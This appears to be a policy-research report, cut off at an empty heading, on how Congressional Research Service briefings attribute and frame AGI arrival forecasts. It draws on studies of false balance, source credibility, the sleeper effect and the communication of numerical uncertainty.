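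The 2023 overview doesn't explain why the estimate is missing. Harris wrote both overviews, so a change of author can't be the reason. Length is a better explanation, because the 2021 overview is 43 pages long and the 2023 overview is only 12. She also referred readers to the 2021 overview and the national security report, so she may have thought CRS had already covered the subject.

She may also have stopped trusting the claim about most analysts. If so, she was probably too cautious. The AI Impacts survey's figure of about 25% by the early 2030s fits "unlikely for a decade" quite well, and it has a named source and a date. The results came out in 2024, too late for her overview but in time for later ones.

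Two Congressional Research Service (CRS) texts from 2025 also leave out AGI. One of them, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is a two-page In Focus, and it shows that an analyst can judge a company's claim even in a short format. It quotes a description, apparently OpenAI's, of how "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". It then adds, in CRS's own voice, that they "still frequently make mistakes". Anyone could check that claim in 2025 by giving the models problems. Nobody could check a claim about 2028 that way, which probably explains much of the difference in how analysts treat the two.

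The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025), a much longer report, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate committee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". CRS follows the quotation with analysts' concerns that licensing would make it harder for start-ups and open-source developers to compete. It also reports the argument that companies may call for regulation to protect their own interests. This is careful treatment of an interested witness, and CRS could treat a company executive's forecast of AGI the same way. However, the report quotes Altman only on policy, not on when AGI might arrive.

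That report quotes a Stanford study's warning that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information" before regulating AI, because by then it may be too late to avoid "existential or unacceptable risk". How long they can safely wait depends on how quickly the technology advances. The report says that AI is developing rapidly and that policy may need to change often, but it doesn't say when the systems that worry the Stanford researchers might arrive.

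Lawmakers were already using the term AGI. At a House hearing three weeks after that report came out, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and told colleagues that its army of machines was a form of AGI. According to the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention, and said that China was making an all-out push to dominate it. He did not say when AGI might arrive. CRS's new report would not have helped a member find out whether AGI was close, because it covered China's AI rules in detail but did not discuss AGI.

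### Uncertain timing and unnamed observers: 2026

The nearest known passage from 2026 is in the Congressional Research Service's August In Focus on AI investment. The service writes that observers generally agree the money is financing a potential transformation of the economy and society, but the transformation's "nature, magnitude, and timing" remain uncertain. "Some industry observers" foresee a "post-scarcity economy", in which AI makes goods abundant. "Critics" argue that such expectations "may be overstated".

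CRS names nobody in that exchange. The page links to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on powerful AI, and the order of the links suggests that it is a source for what the industry observers think. If so, CRS has described the head of a company that builds these systems as an observer and left out his name and the dates he gave. Readers with a printed copy can't follow the link to find this out. Attribution should help readers judge a claim by its source, but without his name they can't take account of his financial stake or his inside knowledge.

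The passage also does not indicate how many people hold each view or how good their reasons are. It gives the critics one short sentence and the optimists one about four times as long. In 2018, CRS had at least said that a small number of analysts were at one end of the argument about combat.

CRS includes several dated forecasts of spending in the same two pages. It says that AI-related investment should exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. "One investment manager" expects about $7.5 trillion of additional spending from 2026 through 2030, and "another investment firm" expects about $7.6 trillion from 2026 through 2031. CRS doesn't name these firms in the text either, but readers can compare their figures and dates. Spending is easier to forecast than AGI because companies announce their plans and people agree on how to measure it. Even so, the In Focus tells lawmakers how much AI companies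 may spend by 2030 but includes no forecast of what the resulting systems will be able to do by then.

Other Congressional Research Service (CRS) texts from 2026 are weaker evidence of avoidance, because their subjects did not require a view on AGI. CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains an executive order from that June about AI and cybersecurity. It uses the order's own terms, "advanced AI" and "covered frontier models", and lists exact deadlines for federal agencies. It also criticizes the order, warning that the voluntary reviews could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part and that the order didn't define the models it covered. The lack of an AGI forecast therefore probably reflects the subject more than any reluctance to make judgements.

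The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) attributes even its basic definition of an AI agent to an outside source. An agent, "according to an IBM definition", can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision. IBM sells AI agents, so the definition comes from a vendor. It seems harmless, but CRS quotes a company for a point that most analysts could have made themselves.

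#### Is CRS silent about AGI?

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, lists about 75 selected products in 12 categories. None of the titles contains "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Eight contain "data center" or "data centers", and others cover robocalls, companion chatbots, facial recognition and the right to control one's own likeness. The list omits the national security report and the 2021 overview, the two that gave a time for general AI.

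However, titles are poor evidence of what the texts contain. Hoadley and Lucas did not mention general AI in their title, so a title search in 2018 would have missed the estimate. The July and August 2026 products leave AGI out, but they are only two of about 75. The term is more likely to appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which summarizes a law with an entire subtitle on AI. CRS also gives Congress tens of thousands of confidential answers a year, some of which could easily discuss AGI dates. The titles support the conclusion that no product on CRS's list has AGI as its headline subject, but not that CRS has said nothing about it.

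### Statements about the present

GAO's September 2025 note on AI agents reportedly described the agents of the time as limited to specific purposes. The House of Commons Library, a research service for MPs that is separate from POST, reportedly stated in June 2026 that AGI did not yet exist. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows whether the document also discussed when AGI might arrive. No POST passage on AGI is well enough established to compare with them.

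Both statements describe what AI can do now, as GAO had already done for other kinds of AI. A 2022 GAO report, which Harris cites in her 2023 overview, identified machine-learning tools that could help diagnose five diseases, including Alzheimer's and heart disease, and found that they were generally not in wide use. GAO's audits also deal with the present. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about meeting federal requirements on AI, and the Congressional Research Service found that 31 were still open in May 2025. These findings are useful for oversight, but they don't help a lawmaker plan for systems that don't exist yet. A fair judgement of GAO would also have to consider its horizon-scanning reports of 2024 and 2026, which are meant to look further ahead.

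Statements about the present can go out of date as quickly as forecasts. From 2018 to 2020 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote that all current AI systems were narrow, and Harris wrote in 2021 that people considered them narrow. By April 2025 CRS was describing models that could do arithmetic and write computer programs although nobody had trained them for either, and that had shown abilities their developers didn't anticipate. Google DeepMind's researchers had by then already classed some chatbots as "Emerging" AGI. CRS stopped using the word "narrow" in its later overviews without announcing that the category no longer fit.

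Statements about the present stay useful longer when they include a date and a measurement. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no model had reached at the time. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) notes that one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed it by May 2025. Because CRS gave a number and a date for each observation, readers can see that the earlier one, that no model had reached the threshold, was out of date within about 18 months.

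The August 2026 In Focus also dates its claim clearly, stating that as of July 2026 there was "no evidence of widespread labor market disruptions attributable to AI". Someone reading that sentence in 2029 will know which month it describes and that they should look for newer evidence. A reader of "All current AI systems fall into the Narrow AI category" would have to check the date on the report's cover.

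GAO's reported statement about agents is about a year old. At the AI Futures Project's estimated doubling time, METR's time horizon grows six- to eightfold in a year. GAO's statement may remain accurate, because an agent could take on much longer tasks and still be limited to specific purposes. But a reader in late 2026 who takes it as a description of current agents will probably underestimate them.

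"AGI does not yet exist" is harder to date, because its truth depends on the definition. The statement is safe under OpenAI's definition but was arguably false in 2023 under DeepMind's. It is also compatible with both the earliest and the latest forecasts, so an MP who reads it learns that AGI has not arrived but not how long there is to prepare.

Readers can learn from a dated forecast even when it turns out to be wrong. In an older Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, Hoadley and Lucas wrote that by some estimates annual AI investment could grow to as much as $126 billion by 2025. CRS now reports that major US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than three times as much. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the estimate was clearly far too low, so Congress can be more sceptical of the next modest projection. The same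 paragraph of the older report includes a claim that AGI was many decades away, but it gives no date, so Congress can't learn from it in the same way.

### The passages compared

| CRS text | Wording on timing | Who is cited | Date or probability | Does the analyst weigh the claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoadley and Lucas, April 2018 | "Many decades" before general AI | "Experts"; footnote to a 2016 White House report | A minimum wait; no year or probability | Reports broad agreement, without reasons |
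| Sayler, November 2019 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Congressional Research Service, November 2020 | Same | "Experts"; footnote leads to the wrong source | Same | Same |
| Harris, May 2021 | "Unlikely to occur for a decade or longer" | "Most analysts"; no footnote | A minimum wait; "unlikely" without a number | Reports a majority view, then two views on how AI could get there |
| Harris, August 2023 | None | Not applicable | None | Not on AGI |
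| Congressional Research Service, April 2025 | None | Not applicable | None | Not on AGI; corrects a claim about reasoning models |
| Congressional Research Service, June 2025 | None | Altman, on licensing only | None | Not on AGI; reports doubts about companies' motives |
| Congressional Research Service, July 2026 | None | Not applicable | None | Not on AGI; criticizes the design of an executive order |
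| Congressional Research Service, August 2026 | "Timing" of a wider transformation is "uncertain" | "Some industry observers" and "critics"; link to Amodei's essay | None | No |

One of the three suspected habits is clear in CRS's texts. Whenever CRS discusses the future of general AI, or the wider transformation it might bring, it attributes the view to someone else, but to groups such as "experts", "most analysts" and "critics" rather than to people whose record or interests a reader could check. The 2018 and 2019 footnotes at least lead to a source. The 2021 sentence cites no source, and the 2026 passage gives its sources only through links.

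No CRS text in the table gives a range of dates. The early ones report a single minimum, which is a stronger claim than a range because it leaves out everyone who expected AGI sooner. The August 2026 text describes two opposing opinions but gives no dates, so readers can't tell how far apart the two are.

None of these texts gives a calendar year for AGI, but until 2021 CRS told Congress roughly how long to expect to wait. Its estimates made early arrival look improbable, which put them closer to the sceptics' view than to that of company executives who expect AGI soon. CRS gave these estimates when it could describe experts as largely agreed. By 2026 it described observers as divided and gave no estimate. We would expect this change from analysts who avoid taking sides, but the later texts also differ in subject and length, and there are too few of them to rule out a simpler explanation.

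## Does quoting a company executive beside a sceptic make the forecast more believable?

By August 2026, CRS was describing opinion on AI's future by contrasting "some industry observers" with "critics". If an analyst presents an AGI forecast this way, quoting a company executive who expects AGI soon and then a sceptic who doesn't, the forecast will probably become slightly more believable to readers who thought it far-fetched and slightly less believable to readers who already accepted it. This is a best guess from experiments on films, economics, climate change and advertising. None of them used an AGI forecast or tested legislative staff.

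### Why credibility could rise or fall

Readers may find a person more credible because CRS quotes them. A staffer could reasonably assume that an analyst with only two pages would not give a line to a forecast she considered worthless. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, in which credible sources changed attitudes more than less credible ones by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, measured right after the message. A difference of 0.4 means that the average person who heard from the credible source would be more persuaded than about 65% of those who heard from the other one. A company executive might gain some of that advantage if readers think of CRS as the source.

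Quoting one person on each side could suggest that experts are evenly split. Months later, a staffer may remember the predicted date but not who predicted it.

Naming the executive as the source shows readers that the forecast comes from someone who could profit from it. Credibility depends on both expertise and trustworthiness, so a financial stake can hurt an executive's credibility even when inside knowledge helps it. The sceptic's reply could then make the forecast look like an outlier, especially if the sceptic mentions that most researchers disagree with it.

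### How much should a quotation change a reader's mind?

The answer depends on why the analyst included the forecast. Suppose a staffer gives an executive's forecast a 10% chance of being right, and believes the analyst screens claims well enough that she is three times as likely to quote a true one as a false one. Of 100 claims like this, 10 would be true and 90 false. If she quotes 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, her briefings will contain 6 true claims and 18 false ones. Six out of 24 is 25%, so seeing the forecast quoted should raise the staffer's belief in it from 10% to 25%.

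Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting belief *p* and any ratio *L* between the chance that she quotes a true claim and the chance that she quotes a false one:

belief after seeing the quotation = *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 3, this is 0.3 / 1.2, or 25%. If the analyst instead reports every prominent claim, true or false, *L* is 1 and the staffer should stay at 10%.

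| What the staffer believes about the analyst | True claims she quotes | False claims she quotes | His belief if she quotes the forecast | His belief if she leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She screens claims | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| She reports every prominent claim | 100% | 100% | 10% | Cannot happen |
| Either is equally likely | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |

A staffer who doesn't know which kind of analyst he is reading should end up at 13%, well below the midpoint between 10% and 25%. An analyst who reports everything is more likely to quote any particular claim than one who screens, so seeing the forecast in print is some evidence that the analyst doesn't screen.

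Leaving a forecast out can influence readers too. If the staffer trusts the analyst to screen forecasts, her omitting one should lower his belief in it from 10% to about 5%. CRS's overviews stopped mentioning general AI after 2021, and a reader who assumed that CRS had considered and rejected the early forecasts would have become more sceptical for no good reason.

The example's threefold ratio is high for AGI forecasts, because nobody can yet check whether the predicted dates are right. An analyst can screen out forecasts with poor reasoning or no evidence, but a well-argued forecast may still be wrong.

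Legislative analysts also probably don't screen forecasts very much. The CRS staff union says reviewers told some analysts to report only what others had said, and POST disowns the opinions in its briefings. If analysts mostly quote whoever is prominent, companies have some influence over what gets quoted, because a well-publicized essay by a chief executive makes his forecast prominent whether or not it is right. A forecast's appearance in such a briefing therefore gives readers almost no reason to believe it.

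The company executive's prediction is separate evidence. If he would predict early AGI whatever his researchers told him, his prediction has no value as evidence. If he would be twice as likely to predict it when it was true as when it was false, a reader who gave early AGI a 10% chance should raise that to about 18%. But a reader who has already taken Amodei's essay into account shouldn't count it again when a CRS briefing cites it. Double counting is hard to avoid when the briefing attributes the view to "industry observers", because the reader can't tell that it came from the same essay.

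### False balance in the newspapers

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Press critics were already complaining about it in the 1990s. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, tried to measure it in reporting on global warming, using a sample of 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

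Of the 340 articles analyzed for how they covered the human contribution to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes could explain all of it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists thought. About 6% emphasized the doubts, and another 6% left them out. Newspaper coverage did not differ significantly from scientific opinion in 1988 or 1989, but it did in every year from 1990 on.

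Boykoff and Boykoff argued that reporters distorted the science by following a professional norm of fairness. They did not accuse reporters of favouring a party. They also quoted earlier researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks", because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check scientific claims. Many CRS analysts are in a similar position when an office wants an answer on AGI by the end of the day.

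One weakness of their study is that they also treated coverage of what to do about warming as biased when it departed from what they took to be scientific agreement on immediate, mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that they found real problems in how reporters described the science, but objects that they conflated it with the question of what ought to be done. On this view, the contested aspects of climate change deserve a debate, but others don't. An AGI briefing needs to separate its questions in the same way. Testing can often establish what an AI system can do today, but when AGI will arrive has to be forecast, and whether Congress should license AI developers depends partly on values. An analyst who gives equal space to both sides on licensing has no reason to do the same on a test result.

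### What two opposing quotations do to readers

Counting articles can't show whether readers were misled. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this by telling people exactly how many experts held each view and also showing some of them two conflicting quotations. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. In one he reviews, a comment from a disagreeing expert did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers.

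His first three studies used film reviews and had 740 participants in total after exclusions. Each person estimated a review website's overall score, from 0 to 100, for ten unnamed films. Critics had largely praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. People in the "balance" group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, each labelled as such.

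The excerpts made people worse at telling the praised films from the divisive ones. They did worse than the group that saw only the counts by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before scoring the film. The effect was modest in points. The praised films averaged 88.4 instead of 90.0 in the first study and 84.0 instead of 88.9 in the third, while scores for the divisive films fell by about two points at most.

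Koehler then turned to economics and analysed responses from 393 people. Each read one statement and saw what share of a panel of prominent economists agreed with it. The economists largely agreed with each other on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and only 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two. On one, 40% agreed that automation was a central reason for stagnant American wages, 35% were uncertain and 24% disagreed.

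Adding one comment from each side made the economists seem to agree less on the statements where they did agree, but made little difference on the divisive ones. This interaction was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation not otherwise explained by the analysis (partial eta squared = .028). People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the carbon tax and the other high-consensus statement to guide government policy.

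The order of the comments may also matter. Readers rated the case for using expert opinion to guide policy at 3.25 out of 5 when the expert who agreed with the statement came first, and at 2.87 when the expert who disagreed came first. But order had no effect on how much agreement readers perceived, so this single difference could be due to chance. CRS put the optimists first in its August 2026 In Focus.

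Koehler offers several explanations for why two sentences would matter to someone who has the exact numbers, without settling on one. One is that people are bad at discounting evidence that someone chose because it was unusual. In an older experiment, participants saw an interview with a cruel prison guard and generalized from him to other guards, even when they knew he was atypical. People who see two options may also tend to give each equal weight, and open conflict may make them feel less certain about everything.

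The tendency to split the difference would help explain why quoting both sides could move different readers in opposite directions. Suppose a company executive gives AGI an 80% chance by 2030 and a sceptic gives it 2% (both figures are invented). A reader who gave them equal weight would arrive at 41%, which would raise her estimate if she had started at 10% and lower it if she had started at 70%. Koehler's participants moved much less than this, but they could see the real distribution, while readers of the August 2026 In Focus have only the two sides.

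### Can a sentence about the weight of evidence fix it?

A weight-of-evidence statement describes how much evidence or expert opinion supports each position. In *When fairness is flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested in three experiments whether such a statement protects readers who encounter contrarian views about climate change. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) gives "climate change is not a problem" as an example of those views.

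Reading the contrarian view made people think that experts agreed less, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Readers evidently made little use of what they knew about the speaker, so attribution alone probably won't prevent this effect. But the effect disappeared when people then read a statement about the broader consensus, and in some cases their belief in climate change and in the consensus grew stronger.

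Koehler's readers also had information about the weight of opinion, and the quotations still misled them. This contradicts Imundo and Rapp's result less than it appears to, because Koehler gave everyone the counts. He could therefore show that some distortion remained, but not how much worse it would have been without them. Imundo and Rapp also stated the conclusion in a sentence after the conflicting claims, whereas Koehler's readers had to interpret a table. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions* (2016) reports an intermediate result, that showing readers how expert support was divided among the claims removed some of their uncertainty. A sentence about the balance of expert opinion therefore seems well worth including in a briefing, though it may not undo all the effect of a vivid quotation.

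### What readers remember months later

Congress often acts on a subject long after staff have read about it, so the delayed effect of a quotation may matter more than the immediate one. During the Second World War, researchers showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. People have a reason to distrust a message at first, such as an unreliable source, and the message becomes more persuasive as that reason fades.

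People apparently stop connecting the source with the claim. The first explanation was that they forget the source, but when researchers tested them, they could often still name it. A staffer might remember that Amodei runs an AI company and that AGI could be two years away, but not that he was the one who said so.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports, after some earlier reviewers had dismissed the effect as too unreliable to be worth studying. They found that it occurs only when both the arguments and the reason for doubt make a strong impression at first. The effect is larger when the reason for doubt comes after the message, and when people are more able or motivated to think about what they read. A committee's AI specialist may therefore be more vulnerable to it than someone who skims.

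These conditions make a strong sleeper effect unlikely for a bare date, such as "One company executive expects AGI by 2028", because it gives readers no argument to remember after they forget the source. A longer briefing that set out Amodei's reasoning about a decade of steady gains, and then mentioned his financial stake, would come closer to the pattern in the experiments. Naming the stake before the argument would be a sensible and easy precaution, though the experiments compared warnings before and after a whole message and may not apply to word order within a sentence.

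Research on advertising roughly suggests how readers treat a source with something to sell. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants (122, judging from the reported statistics) rated product claims labelled as coming from either an advertisement or a trustworthy source. They found the advertising claims less credible at first, but the label made much less difference when they rated the claims again later. Average ratings were lower the second time, so the trusted claims must have lost credibility, while the advertising claims did not necessarily gain any. The study is better evidence that people distinguish less between sources over time than that they come to believe the interested source more.

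The advertising label also made less difference to claims that were already hard to believe. If the same is true of AGI forecasts, pointing out a company's interest will most affect readers who find its forecast plausible, because those who already think AGI by 2028 is absurd have little belief to lose. But an advertising label is a much more explicit warning than a job title, and readers may credit a company's chief executive with knowledge they would never expect from an advert.

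A source can also get lost without anyone forgetting it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on warning labels for false news, describes someone who sees a labelled article and later comes across it without the label, perhaps because a friend sent it. Similarly, a legislative staffer could easily copy "AGI by 2028" from a briefing into talking points and drop "according to" to save space, and the Member would then read out a company's forecast as a fact.

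### Is balance false when experts disagree about AGI?

Koehler cites estimates that about 97% of scientific reports support the conclusion that humans are causing global warming. No comparable majority exists on when AGI will arrive, so quoting opposing views on that question isn't necessarily false balance. The divided economists in his study are probably a better comparison than climate scientists, and adding opposing comments barely changed how readers saw them.

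Lawmakers already describe opinion on AGI as divided. At a House Oversight subcommittee hearing in September 2025, Chairwoman Nancy Mace said that some experts warn AGI or "the singularity" is just a few years away, while others argue that the technology has inherent limitations and that the singularity is decades away, "if it is even possible" (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, hearing transcript, 2025). This is a fair summary of who believes what. Amodei's forecast fits the first description, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 fits the second fairly well.

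But her two groups were predicting slightly different things. The early group expected AGI or the singularity, while the late group was talking only about the singularity, which usually means a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Someone who expects AGI in five years and the singularity in 30 could belong to both groups. An analyst who copied Mace's contrast into a briefing would be reporting a disagreement that arises partly because the groups used different terms.

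Whether quoting both sides creates false balance also depends on how specific the claim is. Experts are divided on whether AGI will arrive before 2045, so one quotation from each side would not mislead readers much. They are much less divided on whether it will arrive within two years. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence only about a 25% chance by the early 2030s, so the chance by 2028 would be lower still. Quoting one company executive who expects AGI by then beside one sceptic would make a minority view look like the view of half the field. The minority may still be right, but readers should know that it is a minority.

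Quoting two people can also hide the forecasts that fall between theirs. Analysts looking for a contrast will be tempted to choose a company executive who says two years and a sceptic who says centuries, although many forecasts fall in the 2030s and 2040s. In the third of Koehler's film studies, people who read the best and worst reviews rated the critics' overall agreement at 2.53, compared with 3.63 for people who saw only the counts and 4.48 for people who read two typical reviews. These results suggest that quoting two extreme forecasters would make experts look more divided than they are, while quoting two from the middle would make them look more united.

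Legislative staff may respond differently from the people in these experiments. Koehler recruited participants online and paid them 25 cents, for about five minutes' work in the film studies. He chose topics on which they were unlikely to hold strong views, and he suggests that people with firm opinions may find it easier to dismiss an expert they disagree with. A staffer whose boss has already sponsored an AI bill may do that. Staff can also call the analyst and ask which forecast she finds more convincing, which no participant could do.

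A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give staff one of four versions of the same briefing: one with no forecast, one quoting only a company executive, one quoting the executive and a sceptic, and one with a sentence on what surveys of experts show. They would then ask each reader for a probability of AGI by 2030, immediately and again two months later. An 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the smallest in Koehler's film studies would require just under 190 readers per version. Persuading that many staff to answer twice would be the harder part.

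The September 2025 hearing also shows how a company's forecast can gain apparent support when another speaker repeats it. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the subcommittee that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had recently testified that he expected transformative AI "as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027". Hammond named Clark and his company, which is better attribution than CRS gave its "industry observers". But an analyst who later searched the record for early dates would find two witnesses giving the same one, although Hammond was only repeating Clark's. Hammond also assured members that the leaders of AI companies were "deadly serious" about building AGI. If he is right, the forecasts are not just marketing, but they could still be wrong.

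## How do readers take ranges, vague words and missing dates?

An analyst can write "Estimates run from 2028 to 2050", giving only the earliest and latest dates she found without naming anyone, instead of quoting a company executive against a sceptic. The range looks more neutral than a pair of quotations, but readers can easily take it to mean something no forecaster believes.

### One range, two events

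The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It is the experts' median forecast for AGI, if AGI comes before 2100. The median among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) was 2047. The survey's 2028 date is the superforecasters' median for a different milestone, an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median for that milestone was 2030.

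The two groups are therefore two years apart on the software tasks and three years apart on AGI. Nearly all of the 22 years in "2028 to 2050" comes from comparing forecasts of two different events, and one person could consistently believe both dates. The range leaves out a larger disagreement in the survey, where the public's median for the software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

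The range also doesn't describe a single probability distribution. Its midpoint, 2039, isn't a forecast, and a reader can't use the range to work out the chance of AGI by 2035. Even if both dates referred to AGI, 2050 would be a median, not an upper limit, so a reader who learns that estimates "run to 2050" may wrongly suppose that every forecaster expects AGI by then.

### Why the range keeps growing

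Even if the analyst avoids this mistake and collects dates for one event, the span from the earliest to the latest will still grow as she talks to more people. If she picks people at random, the chance that the *n*th person gives a new earliest or latest date is 2/*n*, which is 40% for the fifth person and 10% for the twentieth.

If forecasts in a large group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, and an analyst asks two people for dates, their answers will be about 11 years apart on average. The average gap between the earliest and latest dates is 31 years with ten people and 50 with 100. The middle half of the group's forecasts spans about 13 years however many people the analyst asks. The range from earliest to latest therefore depends as much on how many people the analyst asked as on how much they disagree.

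One person can also widen the range by changing his forecast. In July 2023, Elon Musk expected AI to surpass any human within five or six years, which meant 2028 or 2029. By April 2024, he guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive around the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). A range with Musk's forecast as its earliest date would have widened by about three years in those nine months, even if no one else had changed their forecast. Fortune adds that his forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell.

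### What readers imagine between the two dates

Suppose "2028 to 2050" did describe one event, and a committee wanted to know the chance of AGI before 2032. A reader who thinks every year is equally likely would say 18%, because four of the 22 years come before 2032. A reader who imagines a bell curve with 95% of the probability inside the range would say about 11%. A reader who imagines two camps, one near 2028 and the other near 2050, might say 50%.

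*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which readers differed substantially in how they pictured the distribution inside a numerical range. People who were better with numbers were more likely to picture something like a bell curve, and so were people who saw a best estimate along with the range. Simple graphics also made readers' interpretations more alike.

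*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports partly conflicting results. Its most numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to treat all the values in an interval as about equally likely. An analyst therefore can't count on well-educated committee staff to read a bare range in any particular way.

Readers may also interpret a range according to what they already believe. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, cite research in which people's views on climate change or American gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous ranges. A Member who thinks AI companies exaggerate could read "2028 to 2050" as "probably the late 2040s", while a Member who fears AI could read it as "perhaps 2028", and both could cite CRS in support. This may be part of the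 range's appeal to an analyst who wants no complaints, but the range has then done little to inform either Member.

Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) found in *Making sense of uncertainty* that labels such as "high uncertainty" can draw attention to uncertainty that people would overlook in a more complex numerical display. But some participants gave the labels too much weight and made choices inconsistent with their own values. Participants did better with numerical ranges on questions about a specific possible outcome, and whether AGI will arrive by 2035 is a question of that kind.

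### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

In experiments on facts and statistics, vague words did more damage than numerical ranges. An analyst may prefer vague words because a wide range looks like an admission of ignorance.

Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a note that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The note reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range reduced it by 0.17, which could have been due to chance.

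Across all four experiments, the vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range reduced it by 0.15. Analysts worried about their institution's reputation may care more about trust in the source, which fell by 0.21 with the vague sentence and only 0.03 with the range.

The researchers then tested a real article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Compared with readers who saw no sign of uncertainty, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics. A range may have slightly lowered their trust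 in the number, but it had no effect on their trust in the source.

A best estimate seems to make a range easier to accept. In the third experiment of van der Bles and colleagues, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figures less than people who read a single number. Trust did not fall significantly when the same range followed a best estimate of 116,000. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom. A forecast of AGI between 2029 and 2060, or three to 34 years away, is about as wide in proportion, so width alone may not make readers distrust it.

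In the same experiment, readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was just as certain as readers who saw "116,000" did. So an analyst who writes "an estimated arrival date of 2040" has probably told her readers nothing about the uncertainty.

The fourth experiment, on migration from the EU to the UK, is especially relevant because CRS's readers already disagree about AI. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but a range or a vague sentence affected them no differently from anyone else.

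The numbers in these experiments all described the past or present. Unemployment has a true figure that statisticians can estimate, but nobody has measured anything that determines when AGI will arrive. The vague sentence also contained less information than the range, so the experiments don't show how readers would react to more exact wording, though they do weaken the case for the vaguest wording. CRS probably gained no trust by leaving out numbers when it wrote in August 2026 that the timing of AI's wider transformation was uncertain.

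### Experts who disagree and experts who are unsure

When two sources disagree, an analyst can report the conflict or find a vaguer statement that both would accept. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, compared these options in three studies. Two equally believable sources either gave conflicting messages or agreed on an ambiguous message that was equally informative. People generally preferred the ambiguous message and considered the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspicious of the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

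People strongly preferred ambiguity to conflict when the outcome was good, but they split almost evenly when it was bad. If a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflict, perhaps because one of the sources then gave them some hope. Some lawmakers hope for AGI and others dread it, so it's hard to say which they would prefer. But the loss of credibility did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad, so conflicting forecasters may look less credible to both groups.

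In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a low certain payoff and a higher uncertain one. They treated conflicting estimates and an ambiguous range alike, and avoided the conflicting estimates only when the alternative was the range. Most staff will see only one version of a briefing, so a staffer who reads "some expect it in 2028, others in 2050" may treat the two dates as a range. If the dates refer to different events, she would be making the mistake described above, even though the analyst never wrote a range.

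These results don't justify hiding a real disagreement. If one forecaster is confident of 2028 and another is confident of 2060, writing "experts are unsure" would misdescribe both forecasters, even if it might be more comfortable to read.

### Do policymakers notice how wide a range is?

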